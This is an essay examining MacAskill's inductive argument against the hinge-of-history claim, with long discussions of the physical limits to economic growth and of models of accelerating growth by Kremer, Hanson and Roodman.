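# Whether rapid growth and short AI timelines make the present an exception to the pattern of earlier eras

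## What is the argument from earlier eras, and what would defeat it?

The hinge of history is the idea that people alive today, or in the next few generations, have exceptional power over how well the rest of human history goes. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote near the end of the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), "We live during the hinge of history." He argued that two centuries of discovery have made the world change faster than ever before, and that people will soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings. He thought that if humanity acts wisely for a few centuries, it will survive its most dangerous period and could then spread through the galaxy. Parfit had said something similar in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. At the Oxford Union in 2015, he suggested that ours may even be the critical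 period in the history of the universe, since there now seem to be no other intelligent beings in the part we can observe.

Parfit asserted this in print but never argued for it at length. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of the effective altruism movement, concluded that the claim is probably false. One of his reasons is an argument from earlier eras. He argues that people's power to do good for the long-run future has risen through history and that the causes of the rise are still at work, so later people will probably have more of that power than we do. A common reply is that the present differs in kind because economic growth is too fast to last, humanity can now destroy itself, and forecasters expect transformative AI (AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did) within years or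 decades.

### What "influential" means

People can mean many things when they call a time important, and MacAskill chose a meaning that bears on a practical choice. He defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good a person can do then by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it. Expected good is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Investing includes earning interest on money and using one's time to increase the number of impartial altruists, people who want to do good no matter whom it reaches or when. MacAskill's version of the hinge of history claim is that we are among the very most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomically large number.

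A person's influence depends on what she could do, whether or not she does it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would go on to do and had the chance to steer him away from politics, but didn't take it. That person was highly influential even though she changed nothing. Influence also depends on knowledge. Some hunter-gatherer may have lived at a pivotal time, when a single act would have shaped the whole human future. But he had no way of knowing this, so he could not turn his resources into expected good and was not influential.

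The definition uses our own probabilities, even for a person who lives in another century. Suppose we have a 60% chance of finding the right use for a sum of money and a later person has an 80% chance. If the right use is worth 1 and a wrong use is worth nothing, the money is worth 0.6 in our hands and 0.8 in hers, so we should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 in value to get it to her. MacAskill admits that this is a cold way to think of future people, as machines for converting resources into good outcomes.

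The practical choice is whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5% a year, a dollar invested today would grow in 200 years to about $17,000 in today's money, as Riley Harris explains in his *Summary* of the paper. Taken at face value, this means a dollar spent now would have to do 17,000 times as much good as a dollar spent in 200 years to justify not waiting. Part of that growth only keeps pace with a richer world, but if the return beats the growth of the world economy by one percentage point, the fund's share of the economy still rises sevenfold. Civilisation might also last for billions of years, so a delay of a few centuries would use up only a tiny part of its future. An altruist who cares about the long-run future should therefore save, unless the present offers something special.

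Taking it at face value makes saving look better than it is, because returns diminish as more money goes to the same opportunities, and because funds can be lost or diverted from their purpose. MacAskill discussed the risk of loss in the comments on a 2019 forum post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which was an earlier version of his argument. A fund that runs a 1% risk each year of losing its money or its purpose has only about a 13% chance of lasting 200 years, yet at 5% interest its expected value still grows about 2,300-fold over that time. One commenter replied with the little evidence there is on how long individuals keep their altruistic values, which suggested losses of 11% a year in one group and 18% in another. Even at the 11% rate, the fund's expected value would shrink, because 5% interest would not make up for the losses.

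### The argument, premise by premise

MacAskill's inductive argument has two premises.

1. The influentialness of comparable people has increased over time, and growing knowledge and opportunities were the most important cause.
2. Knowledge and opportunities will go on growing.

MacAskill concludes that the future people to whom we can pass resources will be more influential than we are. He is comparing only "comparable" people, meaning those with means and education. A poor farmer in the Central African Republic today lacks the opportunities he has in mind, and he does not claim otherwise.

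MacAskill supports the first premise with the example of a well-educated European in 1600 who has money to give away. He thinks we should want that person to pass the money on to us. Opportunities to shape the long-run future were poor. An asteroid or a supervolcano could have ended humanity then as now, but nobody knew of the danger or could have done anything about it. He allows one possible exception, the chance to shape lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. Scientific knowledge was also poor. An educated person in 1600 still believed that witches could summon storms, that werewolves lived in Belgium, that piles of straw generated mice, and that a corpse would bleed in the presence of its murderer. That person had no idea how long the human future might be and could not make a reasonable guess about how to improve it.

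MacAskill puts most weight on morals. Europeans in 1600 commonly considered slavery and steep social hierarchy natural, ranked women and people of other races and religions below European Christian men, and celebrated torture. A donor with those convictions would have had very different priorities from ours.

The comparison is harder to make with recent decades. By 1970 a thoughtful person could have known that new technology might threaten human survival, and computing pioneers such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good had already raised possible dangers from AI. MacAskill still thinks that donors today are better placed. A few decades ago, he argues, people could do little about misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) or engineered organisms. Scientists developed the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and agreed on the human causes of climate change between the 1970s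 and the 1990s. The success of deep learning, which gave safety researchers a better idea of what kind of system they had to make safe, came later still. Population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with the value of bringing people into existence, became a serious field only after Parfit's 1984 book. MacAskill doubts that anyone without it would reliably have prioritized existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential).

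He finds the same pattern when he sets the long run aside and asks how much good people could do for their own contemporaries. The best chances were not used up as the world grew richer. In the 1920s nobody had cheap life-saving medicines to give to the poorest people. By the 1970s donors did, and the eradication of smallpox proved extremely cost-effective. But aid also has a long history of failures, and MacAskill doubts that a donor of the time could have told in advance which projects would succeed.

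The second premise depends on why influence has risen. If growing knowledge caused the rise, influence should keep rising for as long as people keep learning, and there is plenty left to learn. We do not know how large a disaster would have to be to kill everyone, or how likely civilisation would be to recover from a smaller one. Nobody forecasts well more than a few years ahead, and philosophers have no good theory of how to weigh a tiny probability of an enormous good. Progress on any of these problems could change where a careful donor gives. Future people may also be cleverer than we are, with better schooling, nutrition and tools, and if our present moral mistakes are bad enough, even our best-intended efforts may be doing harm.

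MacAskill does not advise saving for ever. He expects learning to slow down eventually, and each generation that waits has less future left to improve, so at some point the cost of delay outgrows anything that further waiting would teach. He accepts that the trend will end, then, and denies only that it is ending now. (He has since come to take seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2025, but others can hold the argument without him.)

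His paper also contains a base rate argument, which is easy to confuse with the inductive one. Only a tiny fraction of all the people who may ever live can be among the most influential, so before looking at any evidence, we should think it extremely unlikely that we belong to that fraction. This argument requires a count of possible people and a view about starting probabilities, but no history. The inductive argument requires a historical trend and a cause that will continue it, so evidence that influence has fallen since 1960 would weaken the inductive argument without affecting the base rate argument.

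### Has influence really risen?

An induction from rising influence requires evidence that people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1200, people in 1920 more influential than people in 1600, and so on up to the present. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill mostly compares earlier years (1600, 1920 and 1970) with today rather than with each other. If those comparisons are right, we are unusually influential, but influence may still have stayed flat for millennia and then jumped within living memory, and one jump is a poor basis for predicting the next. Mogensen adds that, by the reasoning of the base rate argument, we should also start out doubting that we are more influential than everyone before us.

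How much this weakens the argument depends on the period. Between 1600 and 1970 the missing comparisons are easy to fill in, because knowledge plainly grew. A donor in 1920, unlike one in 1600, had the germ theory of disease. Before 1600 the trend is mostly conjecture. MacAskill's 2019 post lists past times that may have been especially influential, from the hunter-gatherer era, when one person could affect the pace of technology far more than anyone can now, through the founding of the world religions and the drafting of the American constitution, to the Second World War. Those dates do not suggest a steady rise in influence. MacAskill's answer was that in almost every case people at the time knew too little to recognise their opportunity or use it. That may well be true, but it means that the whole trend depends on the growth of knowledge, since opportunity rose and fell.

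Mogensen also finds it surprising, at first sight, that later people should have more influence than earlier ones, since earlier people shape later people but not the reverse. He thinks the surprise goes away only because MacAskill's definition counts much of what earlier people did for later ones as investment. The argument therefore depends heavily on the line between investing and spending, and Mogensen cannot find where it falls. Using one's time to recruit impartial altruists counts as investment, yet MacAskill gives shaping lasting values through a church as a possible example of valuable spending in 1600. If investment meant any use of resources for far-off benefits, nearly everything done by a longtermist (someone who thinks effects on the far future matter most) would be investment, and there would be no choice left to discuss. MacAskill had already conceded part of this in 2019,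 when he agreed with a commenter that spreading a religion is more like passing resources on than like direct work, and said he should take the founding of the religions off his list.

Mogensen's most practical objection is that the trend, even if real, might not favour saving. A donor choosing between spending and investing needs to know which does more good today, but MacAskill tracks only the returns to spending. Suppose that a unit of spending did 1 unit of good in 1600, 10 in 1920 and 100 now, and that a unit of investment did the same amount of good at each date. Spending would have become a hundred times as powerful, but this would give the donor no reason to save, because investment would have improved just as much.

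MacAskill can answer this, but only with an extra premise. Invested money does no good until somebody spends it, so its value depends on how much arrives and on what the eventual spender can do with it. If spenders keep improving and the money reaches them with interest, investing must do more good than spending immediately. Mogensen's two equal series are possible only if enough money is lost along the way to cancel the improvement. In the example, a donor in 1600 who invested for the benefit of today's spenders would have to expect to lose 99% of the money. That is quite believable for 1600, given four centuries of wars, confiscations and heirs who would use the money for something else. But then the induction supports saving only for donors who can count on their resources arriving, and MacAskill has to establish separately that they will arrive.

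Carl Shulman, who works on existential risk, challenged the most recent part of the trend. In a comment on the 2019 post, he suggested that 1960 was quite plausibly a much better time than the present for one extra altruist to work on long-run risks. His reason is that the first people to take up a neglected problem get the best opportunities, and each later arrival adds less. Smallpox eradication, for example, brought far higher returns than the global health work that donors can fund today, when the field is more crowded. Similarly, AI safety was an empty field in 1960, and someone who founds a field does far more than someone who makes it 1% bigger once it exists.

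MacAskill wrote that even a few decades ago an altruist would not have thought of risks from AI or synthetic biology. Shulman replied that Turing, von Neumann, Good and Minsky discussed machine intelligence and global disaster from the founding of AI as a field, and that forward-looking people already feared engineered plagues early in the twentieth century. An altruist in 1960 who set out to list the ways humanity might end would have found both risks.

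MacAskill withdrew part of his claim, calling it at least too strong and probably just wrong, and made a better one instead, that knowing AI belongs on a list of dangers is different from knowing it is the one to work on. He could not say how likely he would have been, living in the 1950s, to pick AI over something that turned out to matter less. He mentioned the Foresight Institute, whose idealistic futurists concentrated on nanotechnology in the late 1980s. The next commenter partly supported him, guessing that altruists of the period would have spread their efforts more evenly over several dangers, including nuclear weapons and stable totalitarianism. MacAskill agreed with Shulman about crowding, but argued that if founders once had population ethics and AI safety to themselves, later founders will have fields that nobody has thought of yet.

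Part of this disagreement comes from how influentialness is defined. MacAskill ties it to a model by the economist Philip Trammell, in which the good that people do at a time depends on their total spending *x*, the rate *η* at which returns diminish, and a scale factor *A* for the quality of the opportunities. On the standard assumption about diminishing returns, one extra unit does *A*/*x*^*η* of good. In the 2020 paper MacAskill identifies influentialness with *A*, which does not depend on how crowded the field is. In the 2019 post he asked at which time we would rather give a longtermist one *additional* unit, which depends on *A*/*x*^*η* and so falls as spending grows. If *η* is 1 and spending has grown a hundredfold, opportunities must be a hundred times as good for the next unit to do as much good as before. Shulman's point therefore holds for a donor deciding when to give one more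 unit, because that donor cares about how much good the extra unit does.

Neither of them offers figures for 1960 and today. Knowledge has certainly grown since then, but so has the number of people competing for influence, and it is hard to say which has mattered more. The claim that influence rose from 1600 to the middle of the twentieth century seems fairly safe, though another commenter doubted even that, because a person in 1600 had far fewer rivals. Since 1960, influence may have risen or fallen. Someone who relies on the argument from earlier eras then has to explain why the centuries before 1960 should outweigh the six decades since. Even if influence is falling, that alone would not favour spending now over investing, since influence would have to fall faster than investments grow. Shulman thought that building a good altruist movement in 1960 would have been better than working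 directly on the risks.

The moral part of the trend is the most open to doubt. In *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?*, Ben Snodin has some sympathy with the view that moral change is fashion rather than progress. If so, societies close to ours in time look better to us only because they think more as we do, and if our descendants may think differently, that is a reason not to leave our money to them. MacAskill noted this problem in 2019, with the example of a Victorian who cared only about Victorian values and might have preferred acting in ignorance to leaving his fortune to us. MacAskill leans towards moral realism, the view that there are moral truths to discover, in which case later people may have discovered more of them. Readers who reject that view can still accept the first premise for scientific and practical knowledge, which makes it weaker than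 he wanted but still substantial.

### What would defeat the argument

Suppose the trend is real, at least for knowledge. Someone who thinks the present is an exception then has to identify a feature of it that breaks the inference from past to future, and most features don't. MacAskill gives no general test for this, but his premises imply that a feature of the present defeats the inductive argument only if it meets four conditions.

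1. **It is new.** The first premise is a record of earlier eras. If those eras had the feature too, influence rose while it was there, and the record already takes account of it. "New inventions are upsetting the old order" was true in the age of gunpowder and the printing press.
2. **It raises influentialness.** A time can be dramatic without giving anyone a handle on events. MacAskill makes the point about extinction: if the risk were high and nobody could reduce it, that would be of historical interest and no help in deciding what to do. The feature has to let a unit of resources do more good now.
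3. **It will fade.** If later people have the feature too, they will have it together with everything they have learned in the meantime, and the case for passing resources to them gets stronger. The fading has to come within the period that our resources can reach, perhaps the next thousand years, and it has to be steep enough to outweigh both better knowledge and compound interest. It must also last. If influence dips and then recovers, a donor who can save for long enough should wait for the recovery. MacAskill regards rapid growth as the best case for an exception, and he finds it wanting mainly on this condition.
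4. **The evidence for it is better than earlier eras had for similar beliefs.** To accept an exception is to set aside a long record on the strength of a judgement about our own time. If earlier generations made such judgements on evidence like ours, and the trend carried on regardless, then our judgement is one more case of the same kind, and we should expect it to fail as theirs did. How much better the evidence must be depends partly on how improbable the exception was to begin with.

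Suppose someone has put off buying a laptop for years because the same money buys a better machine each year. Then her local shop goes out of business, and she reads the liquidator's notice that everything is half price until Saturday. This has never happened before, and a year of technical progress will not make up for the discount. She should buy the laptop now, even though the pattern she relied on was real.

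Suppose instead that the shop is staying open and has just received the fastest laptop yet. This is also new, and her money has never bought so much. But next year's laptop will be faster again, as the pattern predicts, so if waiting made sense last year, it still does. The same is true of the half-price sale if the "closing down" banner has been in the shop window for ten years.

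## How unusual is present economic growth, and why can it not last?

Economic growth bears on two of the four conditions. The present has something new if the world economy is growing far faster than it did in earlier eras, and that feature will fade if growth cannot continue at this rate. The evidence for both claims is good, but when growth must slow is less certain than it first appears.

### From foraging to industry

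| Era | Average growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, until about 10,000 years ago | close to 0% | about 45,000 years, late in the era |
| Farming, until about 250 years ago | about 0.1% | about 700 years |
| Industry, richest economies | about 2% | 35 years |
| Industry, whole world | 3% to 3.5% | 20 to 23 years |

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives the rates for the first two eras. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated the 45,000-year doubling time from a data series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Late in prehistory, world output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years. It had to grow by $1.8 billion more to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace.

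MacAskill, in his hinge of history paper, puts world economic growth today at about 3.5% a year, while *Limits to economic growth* (2022), by the physicist Thomas Murphy, puts it nearer 3%. Part of this is catch-up growth, which poor countries achieve by adopting methods that rich countries already use. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted the growth rate of the most advanced economies, so he uses 2% in *This Can't Go On* (2021). As a check, he looked at the United States, where growth averaged 2.5% a year from 2000 to 2020 and about 2% over the last five of those years.

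The early figures are very uncertain. David Roodman, who fitted a curve to the whole record of world output, commented on the forum post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that the data are too poor for elaborate mathematics to be clearly better than ordinary argument. If the estimate of world output in AD 1 is off by a factor of two, the average growth rate for the next thousand years is off by 0.07 percentage points, which is most of the farming-era rate. The estimated speedup between eras also depends on the method. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of output with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times faster than the one before. By the averages in the table, the step from farming to industry was only 20- to 35-fold.

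Even without good historical data, we can tell that today's growth rate is new. World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. If it had grown by 2% a year for the past thousand years, it would have multiplied about 400 million times, so the whole medieval world would have produced about $250,000 a year in today's money. Foragers cannot have sustained even the farming era's rate of 0.1% a year, because over 290,000 years that would have multiplied output by 10^126.

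This reasoning applies only to averages over long periods. The *End Notes* to MacAskill's book point out that growth might have reached 2% in some single year in 200,000 BC, and historians have described short bursts of unusual growth since then, though some of their examples are controversial. Many societies may have grown quickly for a generation or two and then lost their gains to war or plague. Growth that continues through several doublings is new.

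Technology shows a similar pattern, as far as anyone can measure it. Karnofsky found that Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* starts with stone tools in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 654 pages cover the years after 1500. He thinks such books probably favour the recent past, but doubts that this explains the whole difference.

### Counting atoms

Hanson argues in a blog post, *Limits To Growth* (2009), that growth at this rate must end. He starts with a world economy that doubles every 15 years, which is about 4.7% a year and faster than the figures above. Ten thousand years contain 667 such doublings, enough to multiply output by about 10^200. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms and holds most of the matter within a million light years. Nothing travels faster than light, so people could not reach matter beyond that distance in ten thousand years.

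Dividing 10^200 by 10^70 gives 10^130 economies the size of today's for every atom. With about ten billion people in each economy, every atom would have to support 10^140 people at our standard of living, one person with a standard of living 10^140 times higher, or some mixture of the two. Slower growth would only delay the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would still grow by a factor of 10^3010 in a million years.

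Karnofsky repeats the calculation with 2% growth. After 8,200 years the economy would be 1.02^8,200, or about 3×10^70, times its present size. He estimates the number of atoms in the galaxy by dividing the highest figure he can find for its mass, 4.5 trillion times that of the Sun, by the mass of a hydrogen atom. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so this makes the count as large as possible. He gets 5.4×10^69 atoms, and each would have to sustain about six economies the size of today's.

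In MacAskill's version, 2% growth continues for 10,000 years, after which there would be 10^19 times present world output for every atom in the galaxy. His paper does not show the calculation, but 1.02^10,000 is about 10^86, so he must be assuming about 10^67 atoms. With Karnofsky's count, the figure is about 2×10^16 per atom, which is several hundred times smaller but just as hard to believe.

Errors of this size hardly affect the argument, because at 2% a year the economy grows tenfold every 116 years. A tenfold error in the limit therefore changes how long growth can last by only 116 years. Karnofsky overestimates the atoms available in two ways. First, most of the galaxy's mass is not made of atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) puts the mass of the galaxy and its surroundings at 1.5 trillion Suns, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter, or about 10^68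 atoms. Second, Karnofsky lets people use the entire galaxy within 8,200 years, although light takes about 100,000 years to cross it. Correcting the first error brings the limit forward by about two centuries, and correcting the second probably brings it forward by about as much again. If people never left the solar system, which has about 10^57 atoms by Hanson's count, they would reach one present-day world economy per atom after about 6,600 years.

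Over longer periods people could reach more matter, but not quickly enough to sustain compound growth. Even if they spread at the speed of light, they would fill a growing sphere, so the matter available to them would increase at most with the cube of time. Compound growth at any fixed rate eventually outpaces cubic growth. Sandberg and Manheim estimate the average rate the galaxy could support over 100,000 years, on deliberately absurd assumptions. Suppose people could immediately turn all its mass into 4×10^40 human beings, each producing $1 million of value a year. Over the whole period, that would be a return of 0.08% a year on everything humanity could invest today. If each of them produced 10^100 dollars a year, the return would still be only 0.3%.

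### Counting energy

Murphy reaches a limit much sooner by looking at energy. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, and its use has typically grown by 2% to 3% a year over the past century. He chooses 2.3% for easy arithmetic, because it means a tenfold increase every hundred years. At that rate, in just over 400 years we would use as much power as all the sunlight reaching Earth provides, and in 1,300 years as much as the Sun's entire output. The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, so needing the output of all of them would take eleven more tenfold increases, or another 1,100 years. That makes 2,400 years in total. *Growth Has an Expiration Date*, an earlier article by Murphy for Scientific American's blog network, gives the figure as "inside of 2500 years".

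Waste heat would cause trouble long before then. Nearly all the energy people use on Earth ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. Waste heat is now about one ten-thousandth of the heat Earth absorbs from the Sun, but if energy use kept growing tenfold per century, the two would be equal in about 400 years, and soon afterwards the surface would be hot enough to boil water. Fusion or any other new source of energy would produce the same heat. Murphy thinks energy use will stop growing well before then, perhaps within decades.

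His calculation limits only energy use, and output can grow faster than that. The energy needed for each dollar of world output has been falling by about 1% a year. Murphy doubts that this can sustain growth for long. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Services such as counselling need little energy, but he argues that they cannot make up nearly all of the economy. If physical goods were half of the economy when energy use stopped rising, and all later growth came from services, physical goods would be 5% of the economy after a century of growth at 2.3% a year, and 0.5% after two centuries. Food and fuel would then cost almost nothing, even though everyone needs them and nobody could produce more. One person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that scarce goods must keep some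 minimum share of the economy, and that once they reach it, the rest of the economy must stop growing too.

The last step does not follow. If energy always takes 5% of what people spend, its price has to rise with their incomes, but the things they buy with the other 95% can still get better every year. Murphy has a strong case that energy use on Earth cannot grow at the present rate for more than about four centuries. Whether the economy can keep growing after that depends on how much value people can get from a fixed amount of matter and energy, and critics of the atom argument raise the same question.

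### Value and matter

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected on Econlib in 2009 that economics is about value, not matter. He expected working virtual reality within a century, and asked why each person could not then rule a simulated utopia where growth of 1% or even 10% a year continued forever. The simulations would not need to be accurate to the molecule, so a shortage of computing power need not prevent this.

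Simulations run on computers made of atoms, so a galaxy can hold only a limited number of simulated lives. Caplan's objection therefore works only if each life can become better almost without limit. Hanson replied with a gamble that shows how much better it would have to become. A woman lives at subsistence level, and her wellbeing rises with the square root of her income, so a hundred times the income makes her ten times as well off. She can choose a guaranteed move to today's world average income, which Hanson puts at twenty times subsistence, or she can roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times her present income if they all come up 1. The safe choice would make her about 4.5 times as well off. Winning the gamble would make her 10^70 times as well off, and her chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, so the expected value is 10 times her present wellbeing and she should roll the dice. Hanson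 does not believe that any experience open to human beings is worth such odds.

Caplan answered in a second post, *Robin's Atoms*, by imagining a universe that contains one person and a very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever he thinks of happens. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this man's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours, if he finds virtual reality as good as the real thing. Hanson replied by asking whether the man would risk half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, or live on half his income for most of his life in return for a moment in the machine. If there is some chance so small that he would refuse, the machine is worth only a finite amount to him. Hanson allowed that someone might design creatures who would always accept, so his argument applies only to beings with wants like ours.

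In a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky asks the reader to imagine the best second of their life and to suppose, very generously, that it was worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. He then imagines a year in which every second is that good, and a galaxy in which every atom is a person having such a year. He calculates that an economy growing at 2% a year would reach that level in 9,150 years. (He uses 3×10^8 seconds for a year, ten times too many, so the correct figure is about 9,000.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

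Karnofsky says he never meant this as a mathematical proof. He accepts that people might discover some way of arranging matter that they value vastly more than anything in human experience, but he asks why anyone should expect 2% growth to continue until then, when the trend is only a couple of centuries old. He also assumes that growth means a real increase in whatever people value about output. Someone who thinks measured growth is partly an illusion could expect the official figures to keep rising for longer, but those figures would not measure growth in his sense.

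Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on existential risk, made a more technical objection in the comments under Hanson's post. Physicists conjecture that a region of space can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. If they are right, and no single state has infinite value, then some state is the best possible and value does have a ceiling. But that ceiling could be extremely high, because the possible arrangements of matter vastly outnumber the atoms. If each of 10^70 atoms could be in just two states, there would be 2^(10^70) arrangements. An economy that could grow by that factor could double every 35 years for more than 10^71 years.

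Ord is right that counting atoms does not settle how much value they can hold, but a large number of possible arrangements does not make any one of them very valuable. A pack of cards can be in about 10^68 orders, and nobody thinks this makes a pack 10^68 times as valuable as a single card. Sandberg and Manheim calculate that the volume of the galaxy could in theory store 10^134 bits, enough to write down a number with 3×10^133 digits. They doubt that anyone values only storing enormous numbers, except perhaps a badly designed AI that cares only about the number in its own memory.

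Their figure also lets us test the objection without counting atoms, which is useful because an atom count may understate how much information matter can hold, as *Staving Off Cosmic Malthus* (2009), another reply to Hanson, suggests. Suppose the value an economy produces can rise only in proportion to the information it holds. An economy that started with a single bit and grew at 2% a year would reach 10^134 bits in less than 16,000 years, and a real economy, which starts with far more, would get there sooner. If larger minds or richer worlds are worth more than the sum of their parts, value might instead rise with the square of the information, and growth could last about twice as long. Ord's objection removes the limit only if value can keep multiplying with each small addition of information, and no one has given a reason to think it can.

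Another critic of Karnofsky, in *This Can Go On, Pt. 2*, distrusts the intuition behind the argument. Someone in a farming society told that output would grow 150-fold might imagine every farmer growing five times the crops, but would have no idea where the other factor of 30 could come from. He would still be wrong to call it impossible. The critic adds that a maximum amount of value per atom would be a very strange constant of nature. This is a fair warning against trusting our sense of what is absurd. But the argument requires only that the best use of all the matter within reach has a finite value, not that every atom has the same maximum. That value must be finite if there are finitely many possible arrangements of the matter and none has infinite value. The farmer's mistake about a factor of 30 also gives little guidance about a factor of 10^16 for every atom in the galaxy.

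### How long growth at this rate can last

If people's wants stay at all like ours, growth of about 2% a year can continue for thousands of years, but probably for no more than about ten thousand. This limit is less certain if the future belongs to minds with very different wants. Either way, the period is short compared with the roughly one billion years for which MacAskill expects Earth to remain habitable. Karnofsky infers that ours will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time, because only about 82 centuries of such growth can fit under the limit. He notes that there could be many more fast centuries if the economy repeatedly collapsed and grew back.

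Earlier growth could not have lasted forever either. The farming economy grew by only 0.1% a year, but even at that rate it would have reached one present-day world economy per atom after about 160,000 years. Today's faster growth has shortened the time remaining from well over a hundred thousand years to less than ten thousand.

The third condition requires the feature to fade within a thousand years or so, which is much sooner than ten thousand. A thousand years of growth at 2% would make the economy about 400 million times larger. The solar system alone has more than 10^48 atoms for each multiple of today's economy, so the atom argument does not rule this out. Murphy's limit on energy use does fall within the thousand years, but it applies only to energy use on Earth. Sandberg and Manheim likewise argue, in discussing the hinge of history, that exponential growth has to give way to something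 slower but need not do so soon. The arithmetic also doesn't show whether growth will end in stagnation, a final explosion or collapse.

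## Is growth about to speed up or fade?

Growth at today's rate is new, but it could continue for longer than any altruist can plan to save. Some people who think the present is an exception therefore make the stronger claim that growth will accelerate again and soon peak. A peak within the next century or two would set our time apart from later centuries as well as earlier ones. The argument for such a peak combines a theory of why growth sped up in the past with a forecast that AI will speed it up again.

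### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained the long acceleration by assuming that each person has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people will then improve technology twice as fast. He also assumed, following Malthus, that for most of history people had more children whenever there was more food. Better technology therefore led to more people rather than richer ones, and the extra people had more ideas.

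Together, these assumptions make a population's percentage growth rate proportional to its size, so the rate is *kP*, where *P* is the population and *k* is a constant. Under Kremer's equation, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, rather than the same time, as in exponential growth. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and in the equation it makes the population infinite on a definite date.

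Kremer's most persuasive evidence comes from places that lost contact with one another when the seas rose after the last ice age, such as the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The societies that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth, as the theory predicts, though there are only a handful of such places to compare.

### Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve

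Hanson describes past growth as a series of three modes rather than a smooth acceleration. He took 54 estimates of world output, most of them from DeLong, and replaced the oldest with newer population estimates based partly on genetics. In the equation he prefers, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and grows to become most of it. Scientific journals, for example, have doubled in number about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Hanson's equation fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbolic curve, which implies that output became infinite in 2004.

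If the next mode speeds growth up by as much as earlier ones did, the economy will double every two weeks or so. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, but he was extrapolating from only three transitions, one of them from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. His timing estimates have also been inaccurate. If industry had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. His equation also implied that the doubling time would keep falling towards 6.3 years, but it has lengthened from about 15 years, by his figures in 2000, to 20 years or more.

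In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman fitted a single curve to world output since 10,000 BC, when he assumes that four million people lived on $400 a year each. In his equation, the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is output and *s* is a constant. Growth is exponential if *B* is 0 and follows Kremer's rule if *B* is 1. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a war affects growth long afterwards.

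He then simulated 10,000 futures starting from 2019. The median year in which output became infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that it never would was 1 in 10^69. Roodman still gives 2047 in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026), the technical version of the work. These odds assume that the equation is right, and he found signs that it isn't quite. When he fitted it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated histories. Growth was also unexpectedly fast up to 1870 and 1913, and unexpectedly slow since 1990.

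Roodman thinks the equation must stop applying before output becomes infinite, and he takes its behaviour as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. When he added natural resources to a related simulation, the boom used them up and output crashed. An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to world population and announced, tongue in cheek, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

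### What the ancient data can show

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel found very little evidence for hyperbolic growth. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a single jump fits the evidence at least as well. The archaeological data, which he trusts more, fit a smooth acceleration slightly worse.

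Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that bad data cannot support separate jumps either. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably useless here, because a 1.5-fold error in the population of AD 1 could change the result. But the records since 1500 are better, and he thinks they show continuous acceleration. A theory with three growth rates and two dates of change also has more numbers to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Another commenter still preferred jumps, because it is easier to name specific causes for them than to explain why growth would accelerate smoothly.

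Roodman commented that Garfinkel's work mostly tests whether *B* equals 1, whereas any value above 0 eventually leads to infinite output. He conceded that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and he takes seriously the possibility that there will be no more of them. But he added that episodes are no reason to expect a calm future, since Hanson also believes growth accelerated in episodes and predicts an even more sudden acceleration.

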